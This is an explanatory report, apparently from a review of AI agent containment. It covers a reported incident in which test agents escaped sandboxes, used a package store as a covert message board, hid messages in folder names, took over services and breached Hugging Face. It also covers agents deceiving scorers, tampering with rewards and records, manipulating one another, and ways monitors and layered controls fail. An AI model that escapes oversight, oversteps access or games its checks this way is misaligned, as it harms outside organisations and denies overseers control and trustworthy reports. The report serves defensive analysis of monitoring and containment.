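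In one test, a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with a comment and a follow-up question. Nine days later they were still talking, and had used only about 60,000 tokens. They had also designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux had set up a program to check for new messages indefinitely. Nothing in the instructions would have ended the exchange. An earlier loop had alarmed the agents' owner so much that he shut Flux down, but it turned out to depend on a person who intervened every few messages. Researchers can easily mistake the results of human prompting for something the agents did on their own.

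Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to store a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and added holidays on which agents had to behave in unusual ways. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash tried to make Flux shut down by sending it a manipulative email. Ash also shared the constitution with another agent, Jarvis, without being asked. The researcher could therefore have influenced several agents by editing one document, without contacting each of them.

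The agents resisted other attacks. One refused to broadcast a disguised malicious message to other agents, and rejected more than 14 variations that used fake system commands or claims of authority. In another case, one agent warned another that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two agreed on a safety policy. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses and didn't measure how often attacks succeeded. People also initiated most of the agents' actions, so the study provides little evidence of what such a group would do if left alone.

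### What good behaviour in a closed world can prove

Finding one failure in a system proves much more than finding none, even after many attempts. When a researcher changed his display name to match that of Ash's owner, Ash checked the account's permanent identifier and refused to obey. When he opened a new private conversation, Ash accepted him as its owner, prepared to shut down and deleted its memory files. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, so if the study had stopped earlier, they would have seen only refusals.

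More runs under the same conditions don't solve this problem. If 3,000 independent runs produce no failures, an operator can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but only for similar tasks, partners and surroundings. In most of these experiments, agents interacted with copies of themselves under fixed rules, and no strangers tried to deceive them. In an open environment, a newcomer might supply the committed minority that a stable group had lacked, or give one agent enough contacts to raise R above 1. Agents may also behave differently because they detect the test, as Ofria's organisms did without understanding it.

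Bad behaviour in a closed world can also mislead researchers if an unusual prompt or a particular model caused it. They can check for this by changing the prompt or model and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. But they can't test an agent with every partner or message it might meet outside.

### Agent economies and permeable boundaries

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran in virtual machines but were only partly isolated. One of them, Ash, posted an account of one incident on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The next day, the researchers heard that an agent outside their laboratory had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for deleting confidential information.

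In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of a sandbox to whole markets. Their "sandbox economy" is a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another, for example by bidding for the same hotel room on behalf of different people. They define its permeability as the extent to which events inside and outside it can influence each other. A completely sealed economy would be useless, since the agents couldn't book a real room. A fully permeable one that arose without planning would be the human economy with agents taking part.

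Feedback is the main reason to limit permeability. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs are thought to have responded to one another's sales and driven share prices down suddenly. Suppose that an initial fall of 1 per cent causes selling that lowers prices by another 0.8 per cent, and that each further fall is 0.8 times the one before. The total fall is

1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 per cent.

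If a tenth of the 5 per cent fall inside the boundary passes through it, the outside economy falls by 0.5 per cent. But if those outside losses cause more selling inside and raise the ratio from 0.8 to 0.9, the fall inside doubles to 10 per cent. A boundary therefore has to limit effects in both directions.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents their own currency, with rules for exchanging it for ordinary money and perhaps human oversight of the exchanges. Trades could then happen quickly inside the market while their effects spread more slowly outside it. Supporters of this framework haven't tested whether such a currency would contain a crash. Traders who wanted to avoid the exchange rules would also have a reason to make deals outside the market.

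A laboratory can close its own sandbox, but no single participant controls how permeable a market is. Each company that connects its agents to outside customers opens the market further, and may have good commercial reasons to do so even if a tighter boundary would be safer for everyone. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. An organisation can control every agent in its own system, but in a shared marketplace it has to rely on rules that all the participants have accepted. On the open internet, its agents may deal with agents whose operators have accepted no common rules.

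## Detecting a breach when agents cannot be fully inspected

Agents that behave well in a closed test may behave differently later, so operators also have to watch them while they run. An engineer can work out what an ordinary program will do by reading its source code, but a language model's source code mostly describes how to multiply and add long lists of numbers. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, which training adjusts automatically, and nobody can yet work out how a model will act by looking at its billions of weights.

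Past behaviour is a better guide, but the same model can act differently when its input changes. OpenAI describes an agent that paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems during the July attack, reasoning that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Someone who had watched it only up to the pause would have thought it was staying within bounds.

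### What an operator can observe

Network traffic shows which machines contacted one another, when, and how much data they exchanged. It usually doesn't show the contents of encrypted messages or what a shared service did with a request. When OpenAI's agents went online through the package store, they sent their requests to a permitted address, and the store then sent requests to the outside. The agents also controlled machines at Hugging Face without contacting them directly. According to OpenAI, the agents left commands in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, and the hijacked machines collected the commands and posted the results there. Someone who saw only the connections might have thought that Hugging Face's servers were reading the company's own data.

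System logs record events such as logins, new accounts and programs starting. They can give clear evidence of a break-in, because an agent doing ordinary work has no reason to create an administrator account. But if every run shares a credential, operators can't tell from a log which run used it. METR also found that agents had altered parts of their own records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it reviewed, so operators have to keep records where agents can't reach them.

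Tool calls are the commands that the harness runs for an agent. A log of them records what the agent asked for, but if a command starts a program, the log may contain little about what that program does. The log also doesn't show the agent's purpose. In a hacking test, an agent could use the same command to scan nearby machines as part of its task or as the first step of an escape.

The chain of thought can reveal that purpose to a monitor. One agent in the July attack wrote that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential, "potentially outside intended scope". But a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that influences its actions.

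Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while it processes text. One method is to record this activity during many honest and dishonest answers and train a small classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier can check the model even when the model writes nothing about its plans. However, it may have learned another difference between the answers, such as their topic, and may fail in an unfamiliar situation. Anthropic had a similar problem with the tools that translated Mythos 5's internal activity into text, and treated the tools' output as weak evidence.

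### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that an operator watches 1,000 runs and sees no escape. If each run escapes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

This chance shrinks as p grows. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, the operator can set the expression equal to 5 per cent and solve for p:

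p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

After 1,000 clean runs, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the escape rate is no higher than about 0.3 per cent per run. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5 in 100 such tests would come out clean. Statisticians estimate this limit with the rule of three, which puts it at about 3/n after n clean runs.

At a rate of 0.3 per cent, 10,000 similar runs would produce about 30 escapes. The clean record doesn't rule out that many, but 30 is an upper limit rather than a prediction. To lower the limit to one expected escape in 10,000 runs, the operator would need about 30,000 clean test runs, three times the number of runs it wanted to clear as safe.

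An operator may simply want to know how likely it is that anything will escape. The answer depends on which rates seemed plausible before the test. If every rate from 0 to 100 per cent seemed equally likely, the chance of at least one escape in the next m runs, after n clean ones, is

m / (n + m + 1).

If every escape rate is assumed equally likely at the start, then after 1,000 clean runs there is a 91 per cent chance of at least one escape in the next 10,000. That assumption is too pessimistic for a sandbox that competent engineers have built and checked. But an operator who expects a much lower risk is relying on confidence in the engineering, because the 1,000 runs alone can't justify that expectation.

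These figures also assume that the operator would notice every escape. If monitors catch only a share d of escapes, the limit rises to about

3 / (nd).

If monitors catch one escape in ten, 1,000 runs without an alarm are consistent with an escape rate of 3 per cent, or 300 escapes in 10,000 runs. Operators rarely know what share of escapes their monitors catch. Anthropic's hacking tests at Irregular seemed free of breaches until the company searched its old transcripts and found that Claude models had broken into real organisations.

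### Why a new model or a longer task needs a new record

An escape rate applies only to the model, kind of task and environment for which it was measured. The calculation gives no limit for a new model, even one that closely resembles its predecessor, or for a later version of the same model. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings more often as one training run went on, so a clean record from early in that run would have been misleading by the end.

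Longer tasks give an agent more time to find a way out. Suppose that the 1,000 clean runs lasted an hour each, and that the chance of escape is the same in every hour. The limit for a 24-hour run is then

1 − (1 − 0.003)²⁴ ≈ 7 per cent,

which allows about 700 escapes in 10,000 runs. The real figure could be worse, because OpenAI's agents often turned to more out-of-bounds methods the longer they worked.

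An agent's environment can also change. In July, some agents left keys in OpenAI's package store, and those keys gave later agents a way in that hadn't existed when the earlier runs began. A clean record from before 13 July would not have covered that route.

### OpenAI's alerts and decisions

OpenAI had several warnings before it connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date | What OpenAI learned | What it did |
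|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents going online without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a port sweep | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the package store's failure | Staff rebuilt the store, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
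| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unknown attacker | OpenAI asked the next day whether the break-in had affected its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of the store's access rights | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and made the link |

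The alert on 27 June gave OpenAI a good chance to stop the agents early. The alert was for a port sweep, in which a program contacts many machines in turn to find out which ones respond. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and discovered that agents were using the package store as a message board and to reach other systems. Agents had become administrators of the store the day before the alert, but they didn't run their own commands inside it until 29 June. Stopping the test would have interrupted them before that, although someone would still have had to find and remove the accounts they had created.

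OpenAI's technical report doesn't give the reason for the on-call staff's advice. They may have thought the sweep was harmless because agents in hacking tests scan machines all the time. When real escapes are rare, most alerts are false even if the monitor is accurate. Suppose that one run in 10,000 escapes, and that a monitor catches 99 per cent of escapes but also flags 1 per cent of ordinary runs. The share of alerts that are real is then

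(0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 1 per cent.

Staff who have dealt with 99 false alarms will probably expect the next one to be false too. This could excuse a slow reaction to the sweep, but it doesn't explain the decision to let the test continue. By then the responders knew that agents were communicating and using the store to access other systems, neither of which a properly working agent would have done.

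The store failed late on 4 July, but the alert came on 5 July. WIRED noted that OpenAI had not explained the delay. This time responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken control of the store. They closed the route they had found, but the leaders in charge of the response still didn't know about the message board. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, later wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". When WIRED asked why employees who knew about the board hadn't told security leaders, an OpenAI spokesperson repeated that, with hindsight, the company could have responded earlier.

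Jake Williams of the security firm Hunter Strategy asked WIRED why OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the tests if it had signs that agents were attacking the store. The restart on 7 July is hard to defend on this point because, even without knowing about the board, OpenAI had just found that something had taken over a service its agents used. It resumed hacking tests without the chain-of-thought monitors it already ran on other work.

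### How the two companies made the link

Hugging Face detected the attack without help from OpenAI. It reported the break-in to local police before it knew whose agents were responsible, according to Booth. It had also contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI identified its own models, according to The Decoder. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its data was safe. Neither company knew until three days later that OpenAI's agents had caused the break-in.

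The alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July came from activity inside OpenAI, and at first nothing connected it to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read the 956 stored secrets, took control of a host machine and created another administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Such credentials could help an agent interfere with the monitoring, which is another reason to keep it separate from the systems it watches.

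OpenAI discovered its role in the breach through stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already revoked. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, they would not have set off the alert on 19 July, and OpenAI might have learned of it only from Hugging Face's investigation.

### Missing, unread and misread data

Some of the evidence was never recorded or was lost. The transcripts OpenAI gave METR had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions, which OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct with the time and computing power available. METR estimated the timestamps and checked its method against exact times for 20 actions. Resets of the agents' containers had also erased parts of many transcripts. An operator can prevent gaps like these only by recording more before anything goes wrong.

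OpenAI also recorded the ExploitGym agents' chains of thought, which is why METR could study them afterwards, but nobody was reading them at the time, and OpenAI's automated monitors did not run on those tests. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation.

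The store itself contained a great deal of evidence. The area that held the main message board contained about 20 million files and folders when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. About 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files that agents had posted, and METR worked directly only with those. After an initial check of the rest with an OpenAI researcher, METR thought that fewer than 5 per cent looked like ordinary use of the store. An AI model chose the sample behind this estimate, so the exact share is uncertain. Still, anyone who had looked at a few dozen entries in mid-July would almost certainly have seen that something was wrong.

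OpenAI's staff saw the signals of late May, 27 June and 5 July, so better sensors would not have solved the problem on those dates. The staff who knew that the agents were communicating either didn't recognise how serious it was or didn't get the information to someone who did. The leaders who saw the break-in didn't know about the communication.

OpenAI's first interpretation of the attack on Hugging Face may have contributed. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it initially understood the attack mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The events of early July are consistent with that first interpretation. A security team that finds a break-in usually looks for the flaw, closes it and removes the intruder. But these intruders were the agents under test, and OpenAI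 launched more of them as soon as it had fixed the flaw.

Outsiders have since found activity that OpenAI had missed or had not fully described. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found that agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers from as early as 13 May. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for a way in, but found no sign that the agents had succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the events of 13 May. Its August report does describe an agent using an exposed credential that day to look for a file, but the researchers said the probing appeared to go beyond that.

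Wiedermann-Moeller argued that catching this in May could have prevented the July breach. It might have, but only if someone had acted on it. An OpenAI team saw agents going online without permission about two weeks later, and the attack still happened.

By 25 September, OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties, including governments and universities, about unexpected activity by its models, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. The activity included bypassing access controls and leaving messages on public wiki pages. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had reported them publicly, so a count based on a laboratory's own alerts should be treated as a minimum.

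### How readable the chain of thought remains

OpenAI reports that the models in the July incident were "highly explicit" in their chains of thought about trying to deceive the scorer. METR also found that agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. One possible reason is that OpenAI tries not to reward or punish models during training for what they write in their chains of thought. If a laboratory punished suspicious reasoning, training could favour a model that made the same plans without writing them down.

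The agents may also have been open because they didn't expect anyone to read their reasoning. One speculated that its thoughts "aren't necessarily logged". Their openness is therefore weaker evidence that agents would be as open if they knew a monitor was reading.

Text can also be honest but hard to follow. One agent wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we’ve diverged into swarm/auxiliary." A reader who doesn't know the case might not realize that the agent has left its task to work for the group. METR found such passages difficult to interpret without a lot of context, and sometimes couldn't understand parts of them.

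AI models have to do most of the monitoring, just as they did most of METR's analysis. They also make mistakes. One of METR's AI analysts overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

OpenAI says that the monitoring system it had deployed by August would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents described what they were doing. But OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitor better at finding this kind of behaviour. If the deployed system includes those improvements, it had an advantage that it won't have against a new kind of misbehaviour. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's developers had never seen and count the false alarms.

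All these findings concern GPT-5.6 Sol and the internal research model, which ran in July, so they don't show that newer models reason as openly. OpenAI notes that the later stages of training shape much of a model's behaviour and can differ between two models from the same family. A laboratory therefore has to check the chain of thought again for each new model, including how well it matches what the model does.

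That second check is necessary because, in Anthropic's trials with Mythos 5, what the model said about whether the internet was real could change while its actions stayed much the same. OpenAI still requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever its Astra-class models use tools. If these models' reasoning becomes harder to read or less accurate, the company will lose part of a safeguard on some of its most capable systems.

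## Building containment that survives a failed layer

In 2026, agents got past containers, network rules and a package store that engineers had just repaired. Chain-of-thought monitoring may not stay reliable either. Operators therefore have to assume that some layer will fail, and arrange the others so that one failure does little harm. OpenAI now plans its research environment assuming that agents may take over any single run, service or machine.

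### Why several layers can fail together

Suppose that a virtual machine, a firewall and a monitor protect a test, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of failing while the test lasts. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is

0.01³ = 0.000001,

or one in a million. But real layers often share a weakness. A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats several safeguards at once. To allow for such faults, let p be each layer's chance of failing and β the share of its failures that have a cause common to all three. The chance that all three fail is then about

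βp + (1 − β)³p³.

If β is 5 per cent, the first term is 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, and the second adds less than one in a million. The layers are about 500 times as likely to fail together as the simple calculation suggests. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would leave the figure at 1 in 2,000, but halving β would halve it.

Operators have no good way to measure β, but they can list what their layers have in common. In July, the package store weakened both the outer boundary and the boundary between agents. OpenAI also kept credentials for its security sensors in the same service as its research secrets. A single administrator account that controls two layers can also make both fail, and it's easy to overlook.

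Layers can also become less independent over time. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to a generic AI company that uses coding agents internally. It draws on public documents, so its findings don't describe any particular company. The paper concludes that ordinary variation in daily work can gradually cause this loss of independence. For example, a reviewer who has seen a monitor be right for months may start approving whatever it passes, including its mistakes.

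### Network access and credentials

The safest starting point is to block all outgoing traffic and open only the connections a task needs. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default as part of a security campaign that began in April. It also has rules for outside organisations that run hacking tests on its unreleased models. By default, their sandboxes should allow only one outside connection, to the interface the harness uses to reach the model, and the keys for that interface should stay outside the sandbox.

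For high-risk runs, OpenAI has one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set around the wider cluster of machines. Other controls should stop a run, or a service that agents have taken over, from changing its own network rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the aim is to prevent an attacker who takes over one run or supporting service from reaching the internet through that alone.

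Engineers can also open a boundary by mistake. About a month after OpenAI described that aim, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A second firewall adds little protection against such errors if it reads its rules from the same file as the first.

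Each run should also have its own credentials, which expire when the run ends, to limit what later agents can do with keys they find. Expiry alone would not have been enough in July, because agents that became administrators of the package store could create new accounts there. The system that issues credentials therefore has to be separate from the services that accept them.

An agent doesn't need to hold a credential if a program outside the sandbox adds the credential to approved requests. That program is then a deputy, like Tymshare's compiler, and has to check what each request would do with the deputy's authority.

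### Shared services, controls and logs

The next step is to remove shared services, as OpenAI did with its package store, or split them so that each copy serves only a few runs. If 1,200 agents share one store, 719,400 pairs of agents could exchange messages through it. With 120 stores serving ten agents each, only 5,400 pairs could. All 120 stores would still have the same flaws, but an agent that found a flaw couldn't use its store to tell agents in other groups. Read-only copies of the packages inside each sandbox would leave the agents no shared place to write.

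The firewall, the credential issuer and the switch that stops a run have to be on machines that the agent's code can't change. Logs belong on a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow edits. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed in July changed the logs that its scorers and monitors read.

### Testing the boundary before and during a run

Anthropic asks its outside testers to have the model try to escape the sandbox before they use the model in an evaluation. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape, and is told to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and the sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second one. Testing with the same model makes sense because the sandbox has to withstand that model's abilities. The trial has to be long because a few failed escape attempts are weak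 evidence that the sandbox will hold through an evaluation with thousands of runs.

The testers must also confirm that each task can be solved by permitted means. They must phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment.

A test before launch doesn't cover changes made afterwards. OpenAI warns in its technical report that several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap. The company is adding programs that regularly check whether its controls still work and developing tools that use its own models to attack those controls.

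OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which are decoys such as a fake password that no legitimate task requires. A tripwire may catch fewer escapes than a general monitor, but its alarms are more credible. Suppose that one run in 10,000 escapes, and that a tripwire catches only 30 per cent of escapes but goes off in just 1 of every 100,000 ordinary runs. The share of alarms that are real is then

(0.3 × 0.0001) / (0.3 × 0.0001 + 0.00001 × 0.9999) ≈ 75 per cent.

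The figure was about 1 per cent for the general monitor described earlier. In a hacking test, the decoy has to be somewhere the task gives the agent no reason to look, or ordinary runs will trigger it too.

### What OpenAI's own agents found in the autumn

Before it resumed training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environment. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to send messages between isolated tasks. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October, lists escapes from hardened virtual machines among the findings. The agents used previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in services that OpenAI runs. Several routes were still open after about two months of upgrades since July. OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses and tightened its network rules.

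One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had corrected the error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. An operator who promptly installed every official update would still have had the flaw.

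OpenAI says the exercise found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Routes that take more effort may still exist, and the claim depends on the monitors working. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

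### When to stop a run, and who decides

Operators need to set stop conditions before a run starts, when they aren't yet under pressure to finish it. These might include an unexplained outside connection, a message between runs that should be isolated, or a gap in the logs.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging worrying activity. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, the on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June would have had to pause it.

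A faster response also makes the remaining layers more useful, because an agent needs time to break each one. Let B be the average time an agent takes to break a layer, and S the average time operators take to detect and stop it. If breaking and stopping are equally likely in any given minute as in any other, the agent gets through k more layers before anyone stops it with probability

(S / (S + B))ᵏ.

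Suppose two layers remain and an agent takes ten hours on average to break through each. If operators take five and a half hours to respond, as OpenAI did on 19 July between the alert and the first shutdowns, the agent gets through both layers about 13 per cent of the time. If they take one hour, it gets through both less than 1 per cent of the time.

An hour can still be too long. On 26 June, agents created two administrator accounts in less than half an hour. Carlucci and colleagues found that companies' public documents don't show whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough, given how fast agents act. When Anthropic's new classifier recognises an escape attempt, it avoids the delay by blocking the action before it runs. It also ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic uses a modified version in training. A model that loses reward whenever the classifier catches it might learn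 to avoid being caught instead of staying inside the sandbox.

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the model use it covers. Small detectors check the model's internal activity for every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators.

A stop order also has to reach every copy of a model. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the model family behind the breach had stopped. They later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI is developing a tool to halt every run of a given kind across the company.

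Carlucci and colleagues found that public safety frameworks name someone who can expand a system's use but nobody with the authority to pause or restrict it. Companies may have given someone that authority privately, but outsiders can't check. OpenAI's rule names three teams but doesn't cover what happens if they disagree, though the company has promised to clarify who makes these decisions. The person on call should be able to stop a run without asking a manager. Restarting it should need wider agreement, because restarting wrongly can do much more harm than a few hours of unnecessary delay.

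### Airlock and selective stops

Stopping every agent also stops those that have done nothing wrong, so people are reluctant to do it. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, November 2026) presents a system that tries to stop only the actions that bad data has reached.

A supervising program on each machine handles every message, task and outside action, so the agents hold no credentials for the devices they control. When one agent delegates work to another, the second can never receive a permission the first lacked. The system also records what each agent read and when. After an alert, it marks everything that used the faulty item, directly or through other results. It does not mark an agent that read a file before the file became faulty.

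The default response, full quarantine, pauses all the marked work and blocks its output. The alternative, an optimised cut, looks for the least disruptive set of restrictions that separates the marked work from the actions the operator wants to protect. It counts a restriction only if it will take effect in time, which means that

current time + 50 ms + 400 ms < earliest time of the harmful action.

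The 400 milliseconds are the default allowance for an order to reach a machine, and the other 50 are for planning. Some orders took up to 2.3 seconds in the main tests, so Airlock imposes a broad block, waits for every machine to confirm the final restrictions, and then lifts the parts of the block that are unnecessary.

In one test, an assistant in a smart home read a corrupted schedule and began sending wrong commands to a lamp. A separate agent controlled other devices and never read the schedule. The alert came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work, and the researchers compared what happened next under different responses. These are averages over five runs:

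| Response | Faulty lamp commands | Corrupted answers | Correct commands to other devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Reject the corrupted schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, optimised cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Rejecting the schedule came too late because the assistant had already read it. Full quarantine worked well, but no better than stopping the faulty agent's team. The optimised cut kept the assistant answering questions, but almost all its answers were corrupted. The researchers had chosen not to protect those answers, which would be hard to defend if people relied on the answers. When the alert came before the assistant read the schedule, rejecting it at the source kept all 45 answers correct, while Airlock kept only nine correct.

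Zhan and colleagues carried out 1,832 runs on their test machines and 161 in a physical smart home, and also collected 24,266 simulation records. Airlock blocked every faulty action after the alert in the main tests. It preserved 68 to 96 percentage points more healthy work than other methods that also prevented leaks. Airlock did better on larger workflows, where healthy and faulty work overlap more.

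Airlock's design assumes that agents don't adapt to evade it and that the supervising programs work correctly. OpenAI's agents violated both assumptions in July, when they hid messages in folder names and took over a supporting service. Airlock also needs an alert that correctly identifies where the fault began. It suits what Reid and colleagues call singular governance, where one organisation controls every agent. There, it could contain accidents and malicious text that spreads between agents, but an operator shouldn't rely on it against agents trying to break out.

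### Deciding when it is safe to restart

The laboratories have repeatedly paused work this year. Before the July breach, OpenAI had suspended internal access to its long-horizon model and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. After the breach, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. Anthropic paused hacking tests and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, this time for 11 days.

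A pause helps only if the operator fixes something before restarting. OpenAI's repair in early July didn't keep agents off the internet. In September, the company used the pause to attack its own defences.

A safety case is one way to make such decisions more carefully. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it.

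A safety case for restarting the July tests would have had to support at least these claims:

- OpenAI knew how agents had taken over the package store and what else they had done with it.
- Another flaw in the store would not give agents the same access.
- If agents got out anyway, someone would notice and stop them in time.

OpenAI couldn't have supported any of these claims. The people leading the response didn't know about the message board, the store still had its internet connection, and nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning. To support the first claim, someone would have had to ask what the agents had been doing, although writing the argument down wouldn't by itself have revealed the board.

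In September, OpenAI announced that Astra must pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company, and pledged to slow or stop development that it can't make sufficiently safe. The result of such an evaluation could be one piece of evidence in a safety case, which would also have to argue that the evaluation covers the failures that matter.

Even a careful argument can have the wrong scope. Starting in April, Anthropic made a large effort to secure its own systems, but it admits that this work did not cover evaluations, particularly those run by outside companies. A letter to Anthropic, released by the office of US Rep. Casar, objected that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

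### Whether to disconnect tests completely

Rafe Pilling, a director of threat intelligence at the security company Sophos, told IT Brew that such tests belong in an environment "completely air-gapped away from the internet" (*OpenAI's cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*). An air gap would have prevented the attacks on Hugging Face and on the organisations that Claude models entered during Irregular's tests.

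The main objection to heavily restricted tests is that an agent that can't install ordinary software may get a misleadingly low score. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its old arrangement, which balanced security against the need for packages or web pages in some runs.

Disconnection can also create the impossible tasks that lead agents to probe. If 5 per cent of ExploitGym's 898 tasks needed a file that engineers had forgotten to copy in, about 45 tasks would have no permitted solution. With ten attempts at each, about 450 runs would give an agent a reason to look for a way out. An operator therefore has to check that tasks are solvable in the disconnected environment itself, because a check on an engineer's internet-connected computer would miss the problem.

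These are good reasons to prepare offline tests carefully, but they rarely justify a live connection. Testing whether an agent can exploit a known flaw requires a fixed set of software, which engineers can copy in beforehand. For tests that involve web research, they can often supply saved pages. OpenAI has now barred internet access for its frontier training, which suggests that much of this work can continue offline, although the company hasn't shown how the change affects its results.

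Some abilities are hard to test without live systems, such as finding information that changes from hour to hour. Anthropic treats these tests as exceptions. It works with the evaluator to check whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes out of bounds. AISI's July tests would not have met that condition, because staff noticed the attacks only when an agent used Tor.

Machines in an offline data-centre environment are usually still physically connected to others, and software enforces the separation, so the environment isn't the air gap Pilling asked for. OpenAI's red-team agents reached the live internet from an environment that was supposed to prevent it.

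### Whether containment can make up for poor alignment

Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told IT Brew that the July breach happened because OpenAI was "maybe a little sloppy with their evals". Much of the evidence supports him. The failures included a shared credential, an open network and a recently published flaw that OpenAI hadn't patched. Security engineers knew how to prevent all of these failures long before AI agents existed.

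Anthropic argues that containment doesn't address why a model takes dangerous actions. To investigate one possible cause, it trained a model on 80 real training environments in which agents could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before that training nor several public Claude models misbehaved as much. The systems were simulated and Anthropic had chosen the environments for their flaws, so the experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but not that it caused the July attacks.

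In April, Anthropic paused changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of those in use. Its automated monitors had caught some flawed environments earlier, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings. If a monitor flags 90 per cent of flawed environments and reviewers uphold 90 per cent of those flags, the human check lowers the share removed from 90 to 81 per cent, because both have to be right.

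Better alignment and better containment both reduce the number of escapes. If N agents run, a share a of them try to get out and a share c of those attempts succeed, the expected number of escapes is

N × a × c.

During Mythos Preview's training, about 0.05 per cent of episodes included an attempt, and about one in five attempts succeeded. Anthropic would have to reduce the success rate to 1 in 500 attempts to expect no more than one success in a million episodes. If alignment training made attempts ten times rarer, a success rate of 1 in 50 would be enough.

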